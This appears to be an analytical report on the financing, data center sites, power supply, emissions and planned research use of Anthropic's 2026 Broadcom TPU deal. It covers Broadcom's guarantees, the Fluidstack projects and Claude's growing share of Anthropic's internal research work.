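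Broadcom would lose the full $72.5 billion only if both exposures peaked together and the racks were worthless. If the racks sold for 40 percent of their cost, the loss would be about $33 billion. Broadcom (2026) reported $13.7 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, for the quarter to early August. At that rate, a $33 billion loss would equal about seven months of free cash flow. Broadcom could survive that, but its cash flow would probably shrink in the same crisis, because a growing share of it comes from AI chips.

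The profit on the racks helps explain why Broadcom accepts the risk. Its chip division had a gross margin of about 70 percent in the spring. Complete racks have a lower margin because they include parts Broadcom buys from others. But even a 30 percent margin on $35.3 billion of racks would be $10.6 billion, enough to cover the loss in the middle row of the table.

Wallstreetcn reports that S&P treats Broadcom's promises of residual value support as similar to debt and includes them when it calculates how much Broadcom owes. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time to meet AI companies' needs. Broadcom made the October deal less than five months after the June one.

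Bank of America analysts estimated in August that Broadcom's exposure could reach $370 billion across the whole financing programme, and put its largest theoretical loss in an extreme stress test at $42 billion, or 11 percent of that exposure. In the October deal, by contrast, Broadcom would lose about 42 percent of its maximum exposure if the default came early and the resale price was 40 percent. The analysts must have assumed that the racks hold their value better, that Anthropic and the other customers don't all default at once, or that they default after paying several years of rent.

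Semafor compares Broadcom to a parent who co-signs the lease on a child's first apartment, and also to the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA. The insurers had guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before 2008, and when they lost their top ratings, so did every bond they had insured. The comparison with them is only partly fair, because insuring bonds was their main business, whereas Broadcom sells chips and software to many customers. But a downgrade of Broadcom would spread in the same way to all the debt that relies on its backing.

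### Broadcom's conflicts of interest

According to KSL, Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect Anthropic's access to computing power, as could the conflicts of interest that Anthropic lists in its prospectus.

Broadcom gains as a supplier when Anthropic leases more racks at higher prices, but as a guarantor it would rather Anthropic didn't take on more rent than it can pay. It could use either role to serve its interests in the other, for example by backing a new loan only if Anthropic also buys Broadcom's networking equipment. Anthropic would find it hard to refuse, because debt without Broadcom's support costs more and may be hard to sell in large amounts.

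Broadcom also supplies Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic. If chips ran short, it could favour a customer that pays cash and needs no guarantee. But once Broadcom has guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic's debt, leaving Anthropic short of chips would be expensive, because Anthropic needs working racks to earn the money for its rent.

The conflict would be sharpest during a default, because the customers most able to use the racks would be Anthropic's rivals. Transferring the racks quickly to one of them might cost Broadcom the least, while Anthropic would want more time to pay. The debt agreements may limit Broadcom's options, since the lenders would also want a say.

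### Is money the limit on Anthropic's computing?

Epoch AI argued in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast leading AI companies can add computing capacity. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's American buildout, including loans for data centers, although Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Much of the financing was in place before its revenue rose sharply in 2026. Lenders were also willing to put $4.5 billion into the racks without any support from Broadcom. Epoch AI expects later deals to become larger and cheaper as a record of rent payments accumulates.

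The October transaction supports the first half of that forecast. It is almost twice as large as June's, and a much bigger share of it depends on Anthropic's own credit. Tan said in the release that it showed capital was available for such growth, though he is selling the chips. Lenders also agreed to it with little payment history to judge by, since Anthropic had been paying rent on the June racks for a few months at most.

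There is also evidence against the argument. About half of the junior debt may still need buyers, and the banks thought they might have to wait for the public offering to find them. Anthropic has also warned about suppliers that need outside financing or credit support. And no published rate yet shows that the second deal was cheaper than the first.

Epoch AI's claim about the near term looks right for the racks due in 2027. Most of the money was in place before the first delivery, and Tan worried mainly about whether the sites would be ready. The argument is weaker for 2028, when the 10 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic to deploy would cost $200 billion to $300 billion. If Broadcom supported 69 percent of the debt, as in October, it would have to promise another $138 billion to $207 billion, while its free cash flow has recently been running at about $55 billion a year.

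Lenders may have enough money for that, but they would need to keep trusting Broadcom's guarantees as the amount it guarantees grows, and Broadcom's credit rating could fall well before lenders ran out of money. Other companies could provide some of the guarantees, as Google already does for some of the data centers. Otherwise Anthropic will have to borrow much more on its own credit, which it could probably do only if its revenue keeps growing and the public offering goes well.

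## Where will the chips be housed, and where will the power come from?

Most of the chips will go into data centers in the United States, but Anthropic hasn't published a list of sites for the 3.5 gigawatts. The known sites that could hold the chips have room for about 1.8 gigawatts of computers, and the TPUs due in 2026 will take up more than half of that. Natural gas will probably supply most of the electricity in the first years, partly from generators on site.

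### Anthropic Direct and Fluidstack

Anthropic used to get its computing mainly from cloud companies. In November 2025 it announced it would invest $50 billion in American data centers with the British company Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described this as the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly. Anthropic (2025) expected the sites to open throughout 2026 and to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs.

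This approach became Anthropic Direct. Anthropic reserves buildings first because they take longer to get ready than chips and make up less of the total cost, according to its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). It can then delay buying chips until it knows how many it needs.

Fluidstack rents data centers from developers, installs and runs the equipment, and charges Anthropic for the space and the work. According to Global Data Center Hub, the first Anthropic Direct facility began operating in 2026. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of that year, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

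### The five financed projects

Epoch AI identified five projects whose owners have borrowed money to build data centers for Fluidstack to lease on Anthropic's behalf.

| Project | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
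| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Lake Mariner is in New York, Abernathy in Texas and River Bend in Louisiana. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 started as bitcoin miners. Mining, like AI, needs large amounts of cheap power, so they already had land with big grid connections when AI companies began looking for it. In July 2026 TeraWulf was selling its 50.1 percent of Abernathy to investors led by Fluidstack, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*.

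The five projects are for the first wave of TPUs. The June financing pays for more than 1 gigawatt of racks that will go into Fluidstack sites, which leaves at most about 0.4 gigawatts of space for chips from the April deal. The 1 gigawatt for 2026 and the 3.5-gigawatt expansion together need 4.5 gigawatts of critical IT load. The five projects provide 32 percent of that, so Anthropic needs roughly another 3.1 gigawatts of space. If Broadcom delivers 5 gigawatts in 2027, as Hock Tan expects, the gap would be 4.6 gigawatts.

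At the same debt per megawatt, developers would have to borrow about $33 billion to close the smaller gap and $48 billion to close the larger one. This borrowing would be in addition to the loans for the chips.

The table can also be used to estimate the rough cost of the whole April deal, which Anthropic called an expansion of its $50 billion plan without giving an amount. Tan estimates that chips cost $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, and the buildings add about $10.6 billion per gigawatt if their debt is close to their cost. At those rates, 3.5 gigawatts would cost $107 billion to $142 billion, or two to three times the original plan.

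### How Lake Mariner works

TeraWulf is building the Lake Mariner data center at a former coal plant on the shore of Lake Ontario. Fluidstack signed leases there for more than 360 megawatts in August 2025, three months before Anthropic announced their partnership. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) puts the rent at about $6.7 billion over the first ten years, or $16 billion if Fluidstack uses all its options to extend.

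TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent to pay for construction. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf hands it over, and the project companies use that rent to repay the lenders. The rent averages $670 million a year. Repaying $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent in ten equal yearly payments would take about $470 million a year, so the rent is more than enough to cover the debt, as long as Fluidstack pays it.

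Fluidstack can probably pay only if Anthropic does, so Google guarantees $3.2 billion of the lease obligations. The guarantee equals the debt, which suggests that Google and TeraWulf sized it to reassure the lenders. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes toward the debt.

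If Anthropic failed, Google would probably take over the lease, at least while data center space is scarce, because the building already has power and cooling for Google's own chips. Broadcom would need a buyer or a new tenant for the racks inside at the same time. Google could then bargain for the racks from a strong position, because moving them elsewhere would be slow and expensive for Broadcom.

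Google's guarantee doesn't cover construction, because it takes effect for each building only when the lease on that building begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the work. This is probably one reason they charge 2 percentage points more than the lenders backed by Broadcom in the June chip financing, even though Google is the stronger company.

Construction has gone slowly. The companies expected the first phase to start running in the first half of 2026. In late August, Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) estimated from satellite images and other evidence that the site had 42 megawatts in operation, or 11 percent of the planned total. It projected that the site would reach the full 378 megawatts in the first quarter of 2027. The chips are probably Ironwoods, which fits the link to the 2026 deliveries.

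### Sites announced since April 2026

Nobody has publicly tied a specific site to the 3.5 gigawatts. Several announcements since April name Anthropic as the tenant, and some of those sites are more likely than others to house this capacity.

| Site or programme | Capacity | First machines | Could it hold the April TPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 401 MW | second half of 2027 | likely |
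| Monarch, West Virginia | 460 MW | not stated | no, Nvidia chips |
| Theseus Infrastructure | not stated | not stated | possible, no sites named |
| Preliminary leases reported in June | not stated | not stated | possible, no sites named |

Hawesville, Kentucky, is the best candidate for housing the chips. In July, Anthropic agreed to lease a data center there from TeraWulf for $19 billion over 20 years. The site is a former aluminium smelter that already has transmission lines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026). The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments* puts the cost of the servers at about $10 billion, which Anthropic will fund. That works out to $25 billion per gigawatt, in the middle of Tan's range for Broadcom's racks. The opening date also matches the April deal. However, the cost and opening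 date don't prove that the site will hold TPUs, because AMD's chips are also due in 2027.

Anthropic itself, not Fluidstack, signed the lease at Hawesville. Converge Digest's *TeraWulf Lands $19B Anthropic Lease for 401 MW Kentucky Campus* (2026) reports that "investment-grade credit" will support the lease but doesn't name the provider. Google is a plausible guess, because a month earlier Birmingham Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a story by The Information that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary data center leases and had discussed financial support from Google.

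Nscale's Monarch campus has its own power plant. Anthropic got the space there only because Microsoft gave up a letter of intent for the site in the summer, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. Nscale will fill the space with Nvidia GPUs, so it won't ease the shortage of space for TPUs.

Theseus Infrastructure will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic on long terms. Funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian investment group, will own the company together with GIC, the Singapore state fund that has also invested in Anthropic. Macquarie (2026) announced the company on 10 August and said it would focus first on the United States. Unless the partners bring existing projects into Theseus, its first data center is unlikely to open before 2028, because it would only have started looking for sites in August.

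Lake Mariner takes about a year and a half to go from lease to full operation, and TeraWulf allows 12 to 18 months from signing to the first machines at Hawesville. Both sites already had heavy electrical equipment nearby. Any building that will receive TPUs in 2027 must therefore have been under contract by about autumn 2026. Either Anthropic had more leases by then than are publicly known, or a large part of the 3.5 gigawatts will arrive in 2028 or later.

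There is good evidence for unannounced leases. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study by a campaign group, could identify sites for only 5.9 to 9.6 of the roughly 15 gigawatts that Anthropic has contracted. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*, again citing The Information, describes internal talks about at least 10 gigawatts of Anthropic's own capacity over several years. Developers also have reason to keep quiet early on, since publicity can raise land prices and alert opponents.

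Anthropic would rather have a building too early than too late, because idle chips cost more than empty buildings. Lake Mariner costs Fluidstack about $1.9 million per megawatt per year, and Hawesville will cost Anthropic about $2.4 million. The chips cost $5.0 million to $7.2 million per megawatt per year, depending on how much capacity the Broadcom lease covers. Anthropic would waste $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion in rent if buildings for 3.5 gigawatts stood empty for three months, but it could waste about $6.3 billion if the chips sat idle for three months because the buildings weren't ready.

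### How much electricity 3.5 gigawatts uses

At full load, 3.5 gigawatts would use about 31 terawatt-hours a year. If the 3.5 gigawatts excludes cooling and the sites need 1.2 watts in total for every watt of computing, they would use about 37. The last column compares both estimates with US electricity consumption in 2024, which the US Energy Information Administration puts at about 4,100 terawatt-hours.

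| Average load | 3.5 GW is the whole site | 3.5 GW is the computers only | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.7 TWh | 36.8 TWh | 0.75% to 0.90% |
| 80% | 24.5 TWh | 29.4 TWh | 0.60% to 0.72% |
| 60% | 18.4 TWh | 22.1 TWh | 0.45% to 0.54% |

The 80 percent row is the most realistic. AI chips cost so much that companies try to keep them busy, but demand from Claude's users falls at night and some machines are always under repair. Better Data Center Project's middle estimate of Anthropic's emissions also implies a load of about 80 percent at the sites it studied.

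The share is less than 1 percent, but the demand is concentrated in a few places. Hawesville would draw about 480 megawatts, including cooling, from a rural electricity system that lost a customer of the largest kind when the smelter closed. A utility serving a customer this large may need new lines and substations, even when the country as a whole has spare power.

### Where the power comes from

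On-site gas generators will supply 2.5 gigawatts, about a quarter of the power for the sites that Better Data Center Project studied, and the grid will supply the rest. Counting both sources, the group estimates that gas will provide 87 percent of Anthropic's American power in 2028 and coal 11 percent. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's known sites, including those with other companies' chips, so the mix for the TPUs could differ.

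The figures for coal and gas are high because of how the group attributes grid power to customers. When a new data center starts drawing power, grid operators turn up plants with spare capacity, usually gas or coal. Wind and solar farms already sell everything they can produce. The group therefore assigns the extra fossil generation to the new customer and counts renewable power only if the customer pays for new wind or solar farms. It found such commitments by Anthropic in Norway and Canada but none in the United States, although Anthropic has said it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power.

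Anthropic is investing more directly in gas power by committing $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, according to a *Financial Times* report that Hong summarises. It took over orders that OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, had placed with Caterpillar, and the generators should become available over the next two years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) notes that OnePWR's adviser confirmed a $3.4 billion sale to an AI lab but did not name the buyer or state the capacity.

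At 1.2 watts of site power per watt of computing, 1.7 gigawatts of generators could run about 1.4 gigawatts of computers. In practice they would run less, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators to use while others are being repaired. Neither company has said which sites will get the generators, so they may power TPUs or something else.

### Twenty-year power contracts for five-year chips

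According to Global Data Center Hub's account of the prospectus, some of Anthropic's dedicated power and data center arrangements run for an initial 20 years, with payments that rise every year. They include take-or-pay terms, under which Anthropic pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. At some planned sites with gas generation, Anthropic also bears uncapped fuel costs. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of a power purchase contract for an American company that rents out data center space.

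Other accounts of the filing support most of this. EconoTimes describes the same transfer of fuel costs in the amended 2 November version, and Hong reports commitments extending to 2045, which fits 20-year contracts signed around now. Neither mentions the missing cap, so that detail has less support than the rest.

The cap matters less than it might seem. A gas engine burns roughly 8.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to produce a megawatt-hour. At $4 per million Btu, the fuel to generate a full gigawatt all year would cost about $300 million. Doubling the gas price would add another $300 million, or 4 to 6 percent of what Anthropic pays each year to rent a gigawatt of chips.

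An interruption in the gas supply would cost far more than the gas itself, since chip rent comes to $14 million to $20 million per gigawatt per day and fuel to about $0.8 million. Anthropic warned of possible pipeline bottlenecks at these sites and, in a passage Hong quotes, said it expects "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity". A site that depends on a single pipeline and has no grid connection would lose power if the gas stopped.

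Anthropic also commits to each site for a long time. A 20-year contract lasts as long as four of Broadcom's five-year chip leases. At Hawesville, if the rent is spread evenly, Anthropic will still owe more than $14 billion for the building when its first chip lease ends. If a contract's payments rise by 3 percent a year, the last one is about 75 percent larger than the first.

Long contracts help Anthropic if it keeps growing, because it can put new chips into a building that already has power while competitors wait for theirs. The risk is that Anthropic shrinks or that later chips need much less electricity. Global Data Center Hub argues that a chip lease is at least backed by the chips, whereas a gas plant built for Anthropic has no such fallback. That seems too pessimistic, because a gas plant lasts for decades and other AI companies would want a site with working power more than five-year-old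 TPUs. The argument is stronger for generators that can't sell to the grid, since their owner would have to find a new tenant for the same building.

### What could delay the sites

To house 3.5 gigawatts within a year, Anthropic's partners would have to open about 290 megawatts of data center capacity a month, or more than nine sites the size of Lake Mariner over the year. The 5 gigawatts in Tan's forecast would require about 420 megawatts a month. Lake Mariner's first-year progress shows that this would be ambitious even with many sites under construction at once.

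Before a utility connects a large customer, it has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. Anthropic warned investors that building power plants, lines and connections can take years. Former smelters and coal plants avoid part of the wait, which explains why Hawesville and Lake Mariner came early. The country has a limited number of these sites, and other developers are looking for them too.

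**Generators and transformers.** On-site gas lets a developer start before the grid connection is ready, but the developer must then wait for equipment. In passages that Hong summarises, Anthropic warned that turbines, generators, transformers and substations can take years to obtain, and that their makers face rising prices, tariffs and limited factory capacity. Buying OnePWR's place in Caterpillar's queue was a way to avoid this wait. But if the generators arrive over two years, some will come too late for racks due in 2027. A site with generators also needs transformers, so on-site power doesn't avoid the transformer shortage.

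Gas generators need air-pollution permits and a pipeline with room for more gas. Anthropic also noted that electricity regulations make on-site generation feasible only in some jurisdictions. This pushes developers toward the same few states, where they compete for gas and equipment.

**Partners' finances.** Cape Fear Advisors found in the amended prospectus that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on a partner's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to spend $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, so these conditions are a greater threat to the capacity planned for 2028 onward than to the first TPUs from the April deal.

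**Local opposition.** The Hawesville site had already drawn pushback when TeraWulf announced the lease (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). In New York, where Lake Mariner is, state senators introduced a bill in early 2026 to pause new data center permits (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic faces more risk at the remaining sites, roughly 3 gigawatts, that it may not have secured yet, because opponents can stop a project much more easily before it has its permits.

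A short delay would not necessarily leave the chips unused. Anthropic could put some racks in sites meant for other hardware, since buildings can often house more than one kind of chip. Each site would need cooling and wiring suited to TPUs, and whoever had expected to use the space would have to wait.

### Emissions, water and electricity bills

Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's electricity use will cause 17 to 38 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million, about as much as all power plants in California emit. The 3.5 gigawatts would account for roughly 12 to 14 million tons a year, a little under 1 percent of emissions from the American power sector, if they run at 80 percent load and their sites have the same mix of power.

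The group's comparison of Anthropic with other companies is weaker. The group found that Anthropic's emissions could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined, but the three companies reported a total of 32.9 million tons, slightly more than the middle estimate for Anthropic. The companies' figures also use the average emissions of the local grid, whereas the group based Anthropic's on the dirtier plants that respond to new demand. At the national average emissions rate, Anthropic's electricity use would cause about 23 million tons.

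The group found that 80 percent of the on-site gas capacity consists of engines and simple turbines. These are quick to install, but they waste the exhaust heat that a modern gas plant uses to make more electricity. They also burn more gas and release more air pollution per unit of power, close to nearby residents. Just after Anthropic's public offering, which raised about $81 billion, Worland (2026) criticised the company in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* for relying on gas while saying little about the climate implications.

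Opponents of data centers also object to their water use. Anthropic has promised "water-efficient cooling technologies" but gave no target. Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat, and a site that avoids it usually needs more electricity for fans and chillers, which can raise both its power bill and its emissions.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a more specific promise about electricity bills. It will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that utilities would otherwise pass on to other customers. It will also work to bring new power plants online to match its demand. Until those plants are running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate the price increases its demand causes, and will cover them. It is also investing in systems that cut its power use when demand peaks.

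OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar commitments, and Anthropic was under some pressure. Democrats in Congress had proposed making AI companies pay for any electricity price increases they cause. The White House was discussing a comparable agreement with large technology companies that week, according to E&E News' *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*.

The promise applies fully to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own use, so it should cover Hawesville and the Fluidstack sites. For space in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to deal with the effects. Any April capacity that Anthropic rents through Google Cloud would probably fall outside the firm commitment.

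Hawesville is an early test of the part about grid upgrades. TeraWulf will pay for all the transmission upgrades there, according to the Kentucky file, and will presumably recover the cost through Anthropic's rent. The local utility had lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the smelter closed, so a new customer on the same lines could help keep other customers' bills down. This is an easy case, though, because most of the equipment was already there.

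The part about prices is much harder to check and has no public test yet. Suppose a new data center raises a region's wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour, and other customers there use 100 terawatt-hours a year. Those customers would pay $100 million more each year, and Anthropic would owe them that amount. But nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center, so somebody has to model it. An estimate of $2 instead of $1 would double the payment. Anthropic hasn't said who decides if the experts disagree, or how the money would reach customers.

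Anthropic has promised to cover higher electricity prices, but not the higher gas bills that on-site gas generation can cause. A data center with its own gas generators takes little or no power from the grid, but it competes for gas with households that use it for heating and with the power plants that supply everyone else. Anthropic expects that competition to increase.

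## What will Anthropic use the capacity for, and what does it mean for the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic will use the new chips both to serve customers and to develop models, but it hasn't said in what proportion. In the first half of 2026, most of its computing went to research. A quarter of the 3.5 gigawatts would be enough for a training run about 16 times as large as a leading one from 2025. It's harder to predict how much faster AI would improve as a result, because progress also depends on better methods and, increasingly, on research that AI systems do themselves.

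### How Anthropic divides its computing now

Downing reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, while serving Claude's customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third, or under $3 billion.

Serving means running finished models to answer requests. Research and development covers large training runs, the many smaller experiments engineers do first, failed runs, and the testing of new models. It presumably also includes the computing Claude uses when it works for Anthropic's researchers.

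It is hard to say exactly which computing counts as Anthropic's, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for customers who buy it through their clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer earns a smaller share of the revenue from such computing and may be unable to move it to research. If Anthropic's bill excludes some of this computing, customers use a larger share of Claude's total computing than the accounts suggest.

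Anthropic also published a breakdown of its research computing for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6 percent and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took two-thirds of the half-year bill, those shares would come to about $360 million and $720 million. A single week is weak evidence, though, because one large training run can change the percentages a lot.

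Safety's share of computing doesn't measure the effort put into it, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Some safety measures also run while Claude is serving customers. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's filters against prompts that break Claude's safety rules, cut the success rate of such prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent in an early test but used meaningfully more computing, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That extra computing is presumably counted as serving.

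By 2027, serving customers will probably take up a larger share of Anthropic's computing. OpenAI made a similar shift. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used more of its computing for research than for serving in 2024, then split it about evenly in 2025. Anthropic's new racks will also most likely hold TPU 8i, the inference chip.

But Anthropic could use most of the 8i inference chips for research instead of serving customers. Research agents write code and analyse results by generating text, just as Claude does for a paying user. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever scored well, also consists largely of generating text. An even split in 2027, with about 1.75 of the 3.5 gigawatts for research and the same for customers, is only a reasonable guess.

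### Is Anthropic short of computing?

Anthropic's spending is the best evidence that it is short of computing capacity. It bought $5.0 billion of costly short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which a company with spare machines would have had no reason to do. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so about half went to short-term capacity.

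Anthropic raised its limits on how much each subscriber can use Claude when it announced its first deal with SpaceX, which it expected to "substantially increase our capacity in the near term". The timing also suggests that a shortage of computing capacity had kept the limits low. Anthropic would probably keep some limits even with plenty of chips, because subscribers pay a flat fee and some could otherwise cost more to serve than they pay.

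Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that the market for it is "intensely competitive". Anthropic has just signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars and has an obvious interest in presenting computing as scarce, so these statements are weaker evidence than its spending.

The shortage customers notice is also partly Anthropic's choice. If serving customers takes at most a third of its computing capacity, moving a tenth of the total from research to serving would increase serving capacity by at least 30 percent. Anthropic has instead bought more computing at high prices and kept most of its capacity for research. It evidently believes that falling behind on the next model would hurt it more than turning away some demand for the current one.

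### How large a training run could the new chips support?

Suppose Anthropic devotes a quarter of the 3.5 gigawatts to a single 100-day training run. The table is based on the low estimate of the full capacity, 9.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, and on the assumption that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the full peak speed | 2.3 × 10²¹ operations per second |
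| Useful speed at 40 percent of peak | 9.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Seconds in 100 days | 8.64 × 10⁶ |
| Total for the run | about 8 × 10²⁷ operations |

With the higher estimate of 2.9 million chips, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁸. The run would use about 2.1 terawatt-hours of electricity, and renting its chips would cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so this comparison relies on an older outside estimate. A widely cited estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's run would be 16 times as large, or 25 times with the higher chip count. The largest runs of 2026 are probably much larger than Grok 4's, so Anthropic's lead over them would be smaller.

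OpenAI's chips give a rough idea of how much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. An H100 peaks at about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, so a quarter of that capacity, at the same 40 percent efficiency, could do about 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Anthropic's run would be less than three times that size, and OpenAI has presumably added many chips since.

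The run would also be difficult to carry out. A quarter of the 3.5 gigawatts is about 0.9 gigawatts, and no known site for Anthropic's TPUs has room for half a gigawatt of computers, so Anthropic would have to spread the run over two or three sites and more than 400 pods of TPU 8i. If the slower links between pods and sites cut efficiency to 20 percent, the run would be half as large.

The comparison also leaves out much of what now goes into a model. Reinforcement learning is often limited by memory speed, so 40 percent of peak is too optimistic for that part. Engineers test ideas in many smaller experiments before a large run, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. All of this work, along with serving customers, uses chips that could otherwise go to the final run. Anthropic might well decide that it gains more from thousands of experiments than from one enormous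 run.

### Does more compute still bring better models?

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its developers add computing power, data and weights. They called these patterns scaling laws. They found that ten times the computing power lowered the error by about 11 percent if the model and its data grew to match. By that rule, a training run with 16 times the computing power would lower it by about 13 percent. Modest reductions in this error have often come with large gains in what models can do.

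Epoch AI wrote in August 2026 that growth in computing "has driven much of the progress in AI so far". Anthropic's growth fits that account. Its spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion, while OpenAI's has tripled. Claude improved greatly over the same period. But Anthropic also hired many researchers, found better methods and began using Claude to build Claude, so it's unclear from spending alone how much of the improvement came from chips.

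There is good evidence that training methods matter more than they used to. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Regulators could therefore use that compute as a reasonable measure of a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that this measure has become steadily less reliable. Developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning, model-written training data, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. Still, Epoch AI regards pre-training compute as a primary driver of capabilities, and the newer methods also need a lot of compute.

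Efficiency also affects how many people a given set of chips can serve. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is encouraging for TPU 8i, which improves on Ironwood more in memory than in 8-bit speed.

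Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests that a developer can spend far more on compute and still lose ground for a while. Its compute bill rose by more than 70 percent from the second quarter's $5.6 billion, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others that quarter because its models were less useful in practice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that users disliked several releases of its Opus model and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This is weak evidence against scaling in general, since chips rented in one quarter may improve only the models released several months later.

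The 3.5 gigawatts will probably speed up Anthropic's progress, though proportionally much less than they increase its computing capacity. Other developers are expanding too, so the new capacity may mostly keep Anthropic level with them.

### When Claude does the research

Anthropic can also use computing capacity to do research work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The share was less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家, which also describes the method. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not do any of the measured types of work entirely by itself.

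To get the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Because Claude was assessing its own contribution, any tendency to overrate it would inflate the share, but that alone would hardly explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

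METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied the effect from outside the company. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic's compute spending was also growing about fourfold a year, so it would be wrong to credit AI researchers with the whole doubling.

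Outsiders can't easily check METR's result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

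If AI agents can do useful research, the TPU deal matters more for the pace of progress than the training example suggests. A company normally needs years to hire and train thousands of researchers, but it can start more copies of Claude as soon as it has chips for them. AI-driven work used 12 percent of research computing in July. If that share stays the same and two-thirds of the new capacity goes to research, AI-driven work would get about 0.28 of the 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic could easily give it more. Eventually, though, the agents' experiments would need so many chips that adding more agents would help little.

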